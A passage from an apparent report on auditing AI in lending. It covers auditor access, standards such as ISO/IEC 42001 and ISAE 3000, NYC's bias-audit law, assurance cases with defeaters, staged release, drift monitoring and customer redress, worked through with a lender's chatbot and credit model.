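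*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which lets the auditor query the system. Querying shows how the system behaves, works on any kind of model, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The two papers are compatible because this one is about the minimum access necessary, while the other is about what access is sufficient. How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being audited, as the lender's claims illustrate.

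| Access | A claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The assistant gave the right reply in 152 of 160 agreed scenarios | How often real customers get a wrong reply |
| Data and documents | The assistant stated a wrong fee in at most 0.3% of last year's conversations | What it will do when customers or fees change |
| Model internals | Where debts are at most twice income, version 4 never gives a lower score for a higher income | Whether the income on the application is right |
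| The development process | The lender tested 40 alternative models, and none narrowed the gap at an acceptable cost | Whether a different kind of search would have found one |

More technical access is not always more useful. To check the wrong-fee rate, an auditor needs the conversation records. She would learn almost nothing about that rate from the language model's billions of weights. The claim about income needs a proof, which she cannot get from queries.

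Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for companies that build the most advanced models. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks or months querying several versions of a system and see a limited set of internal documents. At the second, they spend months or more, see some of the model's internals, interview staff and rerun a sample of the company's own tests. The third involves several years of oversight with full access, and the fourth should be able to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors. In January 2026 they judged that only the first was immediately achievable and that the top two were not yet feasible. They expect audits at the first two levels to find honest mistakes more reliably than fraud.

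Fraud is much easier to look for in a credit model, which is small enough for the lender to hand over whole. The auditor can run last month's applications through the model she received and compare the results with the decisions customers got. If they differ, the lender may have given her a different model from the one it uses.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can reach the wrong conclusion about a company even if its findings on the part it examined are correct. An auditor might clear the credit model without learning about a separate fraud rule that later refuses many of the same applicants.

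### A model the lender cannot inspect

The lender rents the language model behind its assistant and cannot look inside it. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* points out that most organisations buy AI instead of building it, which makes purchasing one of the most important points of control.

The lender can still learn a good deal from its own conversation records, including the wrong-fee rate. But it needs the supplier's records, or a report from someone independent who has read them, to find out how the supplier trained the model and whether the training included material resembling the lender's tests.

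Such a report has to cover the assistant as the lender uses it, with the lender's prompt, filters and fee table. An audit of the supplier's general chatbot does not do this, and no audit covers a version released after it was done. The lender should therefore ask for a fixed version, notice of changes and a right of access for an independent auditor. The supplier can agree to this without giving away its secrets. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which auditors can run any test on the model but cannot copy it. One mid-sized lender may lack the bargaining power to insist on these terms, but twenty lenders that jointly appoint a single auditor might have it. Some European banks already audit their cloud providers jointly.

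If the supplier still refuses, the lender must drop any claim that depends on the missing access. This may be tolerable for the assistant if staff take over conversations about hardship. It would be much more serious for a bought credit model with secret inputs. The lender could still compare approval rates among its own applicants, but it could not reliably tell a refused applicant which facts had counted against her, so it should buy a different model.

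### What the assessor sees and what the public sees

An auditor can have deep access and still be unable to show anyone else the evidence. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR worked with internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR does not accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

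Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have some idea of what is missing, but they cannot check whether it supports the conclusions.

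METR's access still gave the public information that was not available from Anthropic's own report. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

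Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety evidence is commercially sensitive or would help malicious users, so outsiders with deep access should study it and publish reasoned conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. She adds that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute.

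A lender has less excuse for secrecy. It cannot publish customers' records, and it should not publish fraud rules that fraudsters could then evade. But approval rates by group, sample sizes, failure counts and the definition of a failure reveal little to competitors. An auditor could publish all of these, send the full report to the regulator, and list whatever the lender asked her to leave out, as METR did.

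### What the standards examine

The best-known standards cover different things, and only one of those below is designed to produce a signed conclusion about a claim such as the lender's 85%.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. To be certified, the lender must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, make somebody responsible for them, monitor the results and correct problems. The certifier reads documents, interviews staff and samples records, but does not have to ask the assistant any questions.

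Suppose the lender decides to tolerate wrong fees in up to 1% of conversations. It measures a rate of 0.9%, records the figure and reviews it every quarter. Its management system may be very well run even though the assistant gives a wrong fee in 18,000 conversations a year.

Medical devices provide an example of this gap. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a certifier had no general duty to examine the devices or make unannounced visits, though it had to act on signs of a problem.

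A certificate does show that an outsider found working procedures for assigning responsibility, assessing risk and following up problems. This has some value, given how many UK firms report no regular monitoring. With these procedures in place, someone at the lender is more likely to know about the 0.9%.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including their competence and impartiality. National accreditation bodies check certifiers, and UKAS, the British one, has been developing accreditation for those that work with ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS would check the certifier, the certifier would check the lender's procedures, and those procedures should catch the assistant's mistakes. These checks can all succeed without anyone outside the lender testing the assistant.

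ISAE 3000 is the international standard that accountants and other practitioners use for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. It sets rules for the practitioner's independence, competence, evidence and conclusion, but does not specify the subject. The practitioner needs criteria clear enough that another competent person applying them would reach a similar conclusion. She should therefore refuse to give assurance that a model "is fair", but she could accept the claim that version 4 of the model approved Black applicants at no less than 85% of the rate for white applicants, and recompute both rates from the records.

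This makes ISAE 3000 the most useful of these standards for the lender's claims about behaviour. Its main weakness in practice is that the lender usually proposes the claim to be examined, so even a flawless report on the 85% figure would leave out any gap between groups in wrongful refusals.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as a voluntary guide organised under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It has no pass mark and no certificate, so a customer can learn very little from the label "NIST-compliant". Validators may still find the framework a good source of questions.

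The European Union is writing harmonised standards for its AI Act. Once the European Commission has formally recognised a standard, a developer that follows it is legally presumed to have met the matching part of the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a developer that presumption. The first draft standard, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025, and the delay in writing the standards was one reason for postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The standards will not necessarily lead to outside audits, because the Act generally lets the developer of a credit-scoring system assess its own compliance.

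### What happened when New York required audits

New York City requires independent bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use these tools must commission an audit every year, post the results publicly and notify candidates (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The auditor compares selection rates by sex and ethnicity, but the law sets no limit on how much the rates may differ.

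For "Null Compliance" (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The remaining employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website has no tool, a tool outside the law or something to hide.

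In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The agency had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Complaints could not make up for this, because applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them. The agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

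The law produced few visible audits, mainly because employers decided whether it applied to them and the city rarely caught those who decided wrongly. It is hard to tell from this whether audits reduce discrimination when they are done. The few published audits cannot settle the question, because employers with good results had more reason to publish.

Financial regulators are better placed because they already know who the lenders are. If they made audits compulsory, they could first require each lender to list its models and name a manager accountable for any it considers exempt. They would also have to recheck some of the lists and audits themselves, which New York did badly.

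### Volunteers in Singapore and a new profession in the UK

Singapore began with a voluntary pilot, launched in February 2025 by the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit owned by a government agency. The pilot paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, across 10 industries (Damazo-Santos, 2025, *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses*). Under the rules in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be live or intended for release. The testers had to examine the whole application, not just the underlying model, and could not belong to the organisation that had built or deployed it.

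The applications included a bank's internal chatbot and an assistant for money-laundering investigations. Standard Chartered entered a tool that uses client data and the bank's market views to draft emails for its relationship managers to send to clients. PwC's *Building trust in AI* describes the firm's role as the tool's independent tester.

AI Verify Foundation reports that testers found it easier to run tests and compute numbers than to decide what to test and what the results meant, and that they needed human experts at every stage. In its *What's next?*, participants asked for standards consistent enough that two testers of the same system would reach the same outcome. The lender could check for this consistency by having two firms test its assistant on the same scenarios. If one firm fails 2% of the replies and the other fails 9%, each figure depends as much on the firm as on the assistant.

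The pilot showed that outsiders can test working bank systems when the bank cooperates. But the participants volunteered, and these accounts come from the organisers and testers, so they are weak evidence about what a reluctant lender would allow. The lessons went into voluntary guidelines, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). (IMDA is the agency that owns the foundation.)

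In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered certifying individual assurance professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with the professionals because methods are still changing, and certifying them now could suggest agreement where there is none. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, work out what skills the job needs and list the information that assurance providers require from clients. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. techUK, which leads an industry advisory group, reports that BCS, the chartered institute for IT, now leads the work on the profession.

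Starting with people seems sensible, but it does not help a lender that has to hire an auditor this year. The roadmap acknowledges that the quality of available services is unclear. When it was published, none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

### Payment, liability and skill

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit when the true level was over it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely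 that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much payment alone mattered. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about fairness. Still, the result is a good reason not to let the executive whose product is being audited hire the auditor. The board's audit committee could appoint the auditor instead, for a fixed term and a fee agreed in advance. Brundage and colleagues list more ambitious options, including payment by insurers or from a pool run by a regulator, but recommend none of them yet because the evidence is so limited.

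Assessors can still be under pressure from a company that doesn't pay them. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, acknowledge that assessors who need a company's cooperation to see its next model may avoid findings that would put their access at risk.

A careless auditor may also face few legal consequences from the people she harms. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had relied on the accounts to buy shares. By similar reasoning, an applicant rejected by a discriminatory model would probably struggle to sue the auditor who had cleared it. The lender could sue under its contract with the auditor, but such contracts often cap damages.

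Unlimited liability would create the opposite problem, since few firms would sign anything about a language model if one missed failure could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, designed to avoid leaving a gap in liability. This is reasonable in principle, but it means little until auditors agree on what best practice is. In the meantime, the lender remains answerable to its customers regardless of what the auditor signed.

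Skilled auditors are scarce as well. The UK roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but relatively few are independent providers. These providers report difficulty finding staff who know machine learning, law and governance, and they mostly train their own. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the most advanced models. The lender will probably need a team that includes a statistician to examine the approval gap and a debt adviser to review the assistant's replies to people in hardship.

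The institution can also test auditors before relying on them. Its validators could plant ten known faults, one at a time, in copies of the credit model and count how many a candidate auditor finds. Suppose the auditor misses six. If real faults are about as hard to find as planted ones, the auditor would sign roughly 60% of false claims. That signature would raise the directors' confidence from 80% to about 86%, rather than the 95% they might have expected from an independent audit.

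## Building the written case and keeping it true after release

By now the lender may have thousands of clean conversations, an expert panel's verdicts and an auditor's report. A director still has to work out what all this evidence supports. An assurance case sets that out in a written, structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and states the doubts that remain.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

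The idea comes from safety engineering. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, engineers introduced the structured safety case in the 1970s to explain how a system's design, checks and tests combined to make it safe. In the 1990s they began to organise the argument around claims and evidence. Standards and regulations now call for such cases in rail signalling, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas, as Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) note in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*

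A case is a tree in which the top claim rests on sub-claims, and each sub-claim rests on evidence or on further sub-claims. Most steps also need an assumption. For example, 3,000 October conversations with no wrong fee support a claim about January only if customers ask similar questions in January.

A defeater is a specific reason why the argument might fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a complaint from a customer who was told the wrong fee. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as reviewers having checked conversations against an old fee table. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence, even if sound, does not support the claim, such as the conversations having come from a version of the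 assistant that customers no longer use.

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach has two main requirements. Wherever possible, the sub-claims should guarantee the claim above them, so that any doubt about the claim must be a doubt about at least one sub-claim. The team must also search for defeaters and record what it did about each one. Some doubts will remain, but someone must have examined them and decided to accept them.

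### A case for the assistant

Suppose the lender wants to claim, "From January to June 2027, our assistant will state a wrong fee in at most 2 conversations in 1,000, and we will repay anyone we find to have lost money by relying on one." A short case for this claim might have six lines.

| | Sub-claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In October, reviewers would have found a wrong fee in at most 1 conversation in 1,000 | 3,000 random conversations, none with a wrong fee | Statistics |
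| 2 | Reviewers notice at least 90% of wrong fees | They caught 58 of 60 that staff had planted | Statistics |
| 3 | The reviewers' definition of a wrong fee covers every misleading statement about fees | Debt advisers and complaints staff agreed it after reading 100 replies | Judgement |
| 4 | Customers will ask similar questions from January to June | October's topics matched September's | Judgement |
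| 5 | The language model and its instructions will stay the same | The supplier's contract fixes the version until July | A control that prevents change |
| 6 | The lender can repay customers promptly | In a drill, staff repaid 50 invented cases within 14 days | A control that limits harm |

The top claim allows twice the rate in line 1 because reviewers miss some errors and conditions change. Line 2 raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.11%, which uses a little of that margin.

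To find the weakest line, a reviewer can ask how likely the evidence would be if the line were false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing this with how likely it would be if the line were true. One measure they describe is:

weight = [P(evidence | true) − P(evidence | false)] / [P(evidence | true) + P(evidence | false)]

The result is near 1 when the evidence is strong and near 0 when it is almost worthless. If the true rate of wrong fees were 1 in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 would contain no wrong fees 74% of the time. If the rate were 2 in 1,000, that would happen only 0.25% of the time. Comparing these two probabilities gives the evidence for line 1 a weight of 0.99.

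Line 4 is much weaker evidence, because October's topics would probably match September's whether or not January turns out to be different. If the reviewer puts the two probabilities of a match at 95% and 90%, the weight is 0.03. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally advise putting numbers on such judgements, and "low" would do just as well here.

This weakness could invalidate the claim. The October sample cannot rule out that every wrong fee falls on customers in financial difficulty. If that is so, and their share of conversations doubles after Christmas from 2% to 4%, the overall rate of wrong fees doubles too. The bound then rises to 0.22%, which is more than the lender claimed. The lender could compare previous Januaries with previous Octobers, which would be much better evidence for line 4. Or it could take a large separate sample of customers in difficulty, so that a change in their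 share would hardly matter.

### Extending the case to ethics

Two groups of researchers have tried to extend assurance cases beyond safety. In "Ethical assurance" (2022), Christopher Burr and David Leslie broadened the method to cover ethical, social and legal goals, and wanted a wide range of people to help deliberate about those goals. In 2023, Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues proposed a template whose top claim is that using a system for its intended purpose is ethically acceptable. Its sub-claims concern benefits, harms and people's control over their own lives, and whether the system distributes these fairly.

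The template would make the lender consider who benefits from the assistant and who bears the risk, which the fee case leaves out. Most customers benefit because they get an answer in seconds instead of waiting on the phone. The risk of a bad answer may fall mainly on customers in difficulty, who have the most to lose. Evidence can establish how large the benefit and the risk are, but no test result can show that the trade-off is fair. A written case at least records who decided that it was, and why. However, a busy director may mistake a moral judgement drawn as a box in a diagram for an engineering result.

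### Cases written to confirm

The main criticism of assurance cases is that people write them to support a decision already made. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

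Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He concluded that, if it had been prepared with proper care, the fire risk would have been identified and the crash would not have happened. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise (Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the passage at length).

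A lender could easily make the same mistake. If the assistant has run for a year without a scandal, the person writing its case will look for documents that confirm it is fine. The motive for writing the case matters too. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners. Twelve said they prepared cases to comply with a standard, regulation or contract, and only six had used an assessment of confidence in a case to help decide whether to deploy a system.

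Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to make the search for defeaters part of building the case. One method is a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the top claim is false. This is easier than arguing that the claim is true, because one strong defeater is enough. Barrett and colleagues want some of the challengers to come from outside the developer so that they are independent, as in any audit.

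A countercase team at the lender might first point out that the lender changes its fees on 1 April, which none of the six lines in the table covers. The claim allows about 2,000 wrong fees in the six months. The assistant has roughly 5,500 conversations a day, and if one in five mentions a fee that has changed, an out-of-date fee table would produce 1,100 wrong fees a day. A two-day delay in updating it would exceed that limit, even if all six lines were true. The lender therefore needs a seventh line, stating that the assistant will quote the new fees from 1 April, and a rehearsal on a copy of the system to support it.

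The evidence that such remedies work is encouraging but limited. Twelve of the practitioners had used defeaters. One said that their organisation had written safety cases for every release of a product, then looked for doubts and found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about a dozen of which had no easy fix. This is one person's recollection, and Diemert and colleagues recruited practitioners from their own professional networks. They did not compare systems whose developers had searched for defeaters with systems whose developers had not.

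Practitioners also complained that they have no guidance on when to stop searching. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) offers some help by sorting defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories. A team could use the list to see which kinds of doubt it had not considered, although a team that already believes its system is safe could still go through the categories carelessly.

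### Whether confidence can be a number

Directors may ask how confident they should be in the case as a whole. Suppose the reviewer is 90% confident in the definition of a wrong fee (line 3), 70% confident that customers will ask similar questions (line 4), and 95% confident in each of the other five lines. If the lines are independent, the reviewer can multiply these probabilities, which gives about 49%. If the lines may depend on one another, the safe method is to add up the doubts about each line, which come to 65%, leaving confidence of at least 35%.

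This arithmetic makes high confidence hard to reach in a long argument. Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a seven-part fragment of a case that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of helping cyberattackers. Being 95% confident in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each part. A full case would have many more parts, and hardly anyone can defend 99.3% confidence in a judgement about the future.

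The 49% is still useful for deciding what to do next. Reading 1,600 more clean conversations would raise confidence in line 1 from 95% to 99%, but confidence in the whole case only to 51%. If better evidence about January raised confidence in line 4 to 95%, confidence in the whole case would rise to 66%. Bloomfield and Rushby call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and say a case does best when every claim has roughly the same high level of support.

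The figure is much less useful as a measure of how far to trust the assistant. It mixes statistical confidence with guesses. It is also the chance that every line holds, but the top claim might be true even if one line failed. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence and got implausible results from all of them by altering the inventors' own examples. In later work, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains.

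Practitioners are sceptical of numerical methods as well. Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of them and only one had a positive one. Some feared that a regulator or manager would trust an unreliable number instead of examining the argument. That worry seems right, so the lender should give directors the 0.11%, which comes from counting, and describe the doubts about January in words.

### Releasing in stages

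A case written before release is partly a forecast. To check it while limiting harm to customers, the lender could first give a new version of the assistant to a random 1% of them for a month, or about 1,670 conversations. If the new version states a wrong fee in 1 conversation in 100, it will misinform about 17 customers that month, instead of about 1,670 if every customer had used it.

Staff could read all of these conversations in about 140 hours. The lender might decide in advance to stop if they find more than four wrong fees. A version that gets the fee wrong in 1 in 1,000 conversations would pass this test about 97% of the time, and one that gets it wrong in 1 in 100 would almost never pass. The lender should choose the customers at random, because volunteers tend to be more comfortable with new technology than other customers. Even then, a small first stage will probably miss rare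 failures. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has only a 15% chance of appearing in the first month.

UK firms can do something similar with the regulator's help. In AI Live Testing, the FCA and its technical partner, Advai, advise firms that are preparing to use AI or have begun to. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and its uses of AI ranged from complaints handling to debt resolution, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. A second group, including Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, began testing in April 2026 in what Retail Banker International (2026) describes as a controlled live-market setting with real customers.

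The scheme's results are not yet public. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, after the second group finishes. Until then, the scheme shows that large banks are willing to test AI with a regulator observing, but not that customers fare better when they do. Firms also have to apply, so the evaluation will provide little evidence about those that do not want a regulator to observe their testing.

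The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that respondents thought deciding when a model is ready can be subjective. They asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is necessary, and whether a model has to beat human staff or only match them. They also warned that a model's behaviour in use can differ greatly from its behaviour in tests. The scheme may help to address these concerns. The FCA's evaluation will be much more useful than a list of lessons learned if it includes the thresholds that firms set and how often live results fell outside them.

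### Noticing that something has changed

Respondents to the same consultation described data drift, in which the data a model processes in use become less like its training data. The FCA expects firms to understand and monitor drift, according to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026).

Lenders often measure drift with the population stability index. They divide customers or scores into groups and compare each group's share now with its share before:

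index = sum over groups of (share now − share before) × ln(share now / share before)

By convention, a result below 0.1 counts as stable. But if customers in difficulty rise from 2% of conversations to 4%, and everyone else falls from 98% to 96%, the index is only 0.014. The standard alarm would not go off, even though this change could invalidate the lender's claim. The lender therefore needs a separate alarm for any group on which the case depends.

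The index can also miss a change in how the credit model's inputs relate to default. Applicants may have the same incomes and debts as last year, yet find the debts harder to repay because interest rates have risen. Defaults will reveal this only after a year or two, but missed payments in the first three months of new loans give an earlier warning.

Reviewers can monitor the assistant's mistakes directly by reading a random sample of live conversations. Suppose the rate of wrong fees has been 1 in 1,000 and doubles to 2 in 1,000. In 9,000 conversations, reviewers should expect 9 wrong fees at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If the lender raises an alarm at 15 or more wrong fees, it will have a false alarm about 4% of the time and detect a true doubling about 79% of the time.

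The lender therefore needs to review about 9,000 conversations, which would take 750 hours. If reviewers miss one wrong fee in ten, it needs 10,000. These figures also assume that the lender knows the old rate. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample too, it needs about 18,500 conversations from before the change and another 18,500 from after.

At 3,000 conversations a month, a review of 9,000 takes three months. In that time the assistant has 500,000 conversations, and the doubled rate misinforms about 500 extra customers. Large, sudden failures are much easier to catch. If one conversation in five contains a wrong fee because nobody updated the fee table, reading 20 conversations has a 99% chance of revealing it. Random sampling works well for catching large failures and measuring the long-run rate, but it is slow to detect a small rise in a low rate.

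Counting complaints can be quicker and cheaper than reading conversations. If one misinformed customer in 50 complains, the lender should receive about 10 complaints about wrong fees in three months at the old error rate and 20 at the new one. An alarm set at 16 complaints would detect the doubling about 84% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That is slightly better than reading 9,000 conversations, but only if staff record which complaints concern the assistant.

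But this works only if customers notice the mistake and the share who complain stays steady. A customer will notice if the assistant quotes her £12 and the lender charges £25, but she has no reason to complain about repayment help she never heard of. To catch omissions like this, the lender needs other data, such as how many people miss a payment soon after mentioning money troubles to the assistant. JD Supra's *FCA Publishes Further Consumer Duty Feedback for Firms* reports that the FCA has praised firms that combine internal and external data to track customers' outcomes, but wants clearer definitions of a good outcome.

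### When the case no longer applies

Some changes should void part of the case at once, without waiting for evidence of harm. The lender can list them in advance.

| Change | Line that fails | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the language model | 1 and 5 | Keeps the old version if it can, and tests the new one on 1% of customers |
| The lender takes on a new group of customers, such as students | 4 | Has staff answer that group until it has a fresh sample |
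| A complaint reveals a misleading answer that reviewers had counted as correct | 3 | Changes the definition and rereads the sample |
| Reviewers find 15 wrong fees in 9,000 conversations | 1 | Stops the assistant quoting fees |

A supplier's update can also undermine evidence other than the clean conversations. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers validated a tool for marking test results using the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, that validation is no evidence that the tool marks the changed parts correctly.

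*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form that would help. For each doubt, the team records which claim it affects, what event would trigger it, how somebody will monitor it and what risk remains. The card for the supplier's update might name the event, the daily test questions that should detect it and the manager who can switch the assistant off. Six of the practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed already update their cases as the system changes.

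If the lender switches the assistant off, customers need another way to get help. If an average conversation took an employee ten minutes, replacing the assistant entirely would take more than 900 hours of work a day, or about 130 people, which is more than any lender keeps in reserve. But if staff took only the conversations that mention fees, a fifth of the total, 26 people could handle them, and a link to the fee table would reduce that number further. The lender should rehearse this handover before it needs it. The FCA's October examples of good practice focus on three areas, including operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

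### Finding and repaying the people affected

Redress belongs in the assurance case because it limits the harm a failure does. A customer who relied on a quoted fee of £12 but paid £25 is £13 worse off until the lender repays her. If she missed another bill as a result, she may also need the late charge on that bill refunded and her credit record corrected.

The drill in line 6 tested whether staff could repay affected customers, but not whether they could find them. If the assistant gives a wrong fee in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, it misinforms about 167 customers a month. Reviewers who read 3,000 conversations a month would find about three of them. The lender could then truthfully say that it had repaid everyone it found, even though it had missed about 164 others.

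The lender can do much better by using each wrong fee to find others. If the assistant told one customer that the late fee does not apply at weekends, a program can search the year's conversations for similar statements, and staff can compare the matches with what those customers paid. The lender should then repay those who were charged the fee, without waiting for complaints. It can do this only if it has kept the conversations and a record of which version of the assistant and which fee table were in use.

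The lender can use the random sample to check how many wrong fees the search finds. Suppose reviewers find 15 wrong fees in their sample over five months, and the search had already found 12 of them. The search would then be finding roughly 80% of wrong fees, although with only 15 cases the true figure could be little more than half. The lender could replace "anyone we find" in its claim with a minimum share of affected customers, which an outsider could test.

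A lender cannot reverse some losses. If a customer in difficulty never heard about repayment help and took out an expensive loan elsewhere, the lender can cancel its own charges and offer her a plan, but it cannot undo the other loan. For failures like this, the written case has to show how the lender prevents them, so its claims about repayment help need stronger evidence than its claims about fees.

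## What supervisors require now and what they could reasonably demand

The lender set its own limits in its written case, such as 2 wrong fees in 1,000 conversations, because the main US, UK and EU rules require firms to control the risks of AI but set no maximum failure rate. Supervisors could set one for some claims. Bank regulators have used numerical pass marks with known false alarm rates for one kind of model since the 1990s, and part of that method would work for the lender's assistant.

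### US guidance that leaves out language models

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management, which covers how a bank develops, validates, monitors and governs its models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the "potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". The 2011 definition used the broader phrase "adverse consequences". Suppose a model wrongly refuses twice as many creditworthy applicants in one group as in another. The new definition covers the interest the bank loses and any settlement it might have to pay, but it excludes the harm to the applicants, which the old definition did not rule out.

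The guidance sensibly recommends that validators examine a model's design, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it in use. The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

But a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so a US bank's version of the lender's assistant would not be covered. A filter that checks amounts against a fee table would not be covered either, because the definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Banks have to decide for themselves how to control both.

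The guidance would cover the credit model, but it is not enforceable. A bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe banking or a breach of the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, under tighter controls. They rightly acknowledge that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and a director who hears that a model "passed validation" should know this.

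The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a bulletin with the guidance, titled *Model Risk Management* (2026). In the bulletin, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on whether such models comply with the law. It also announced that the regulators planned to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and imposes no duties, so it would not by itself set a standard for how well a bank's assistant has to perform.

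### UK duties without a measure

UK rules cover both of the lender's systems because they apply to what a firm does, whatever technology it uses. To hold a senior manager responsible for a breach, the regulator has to prove that the firm broke a requirement, that she was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. She therefore doesn't have to show that the assistant never fails, but she does need a record of reasonable steps, and it is hard to know how many are enough.

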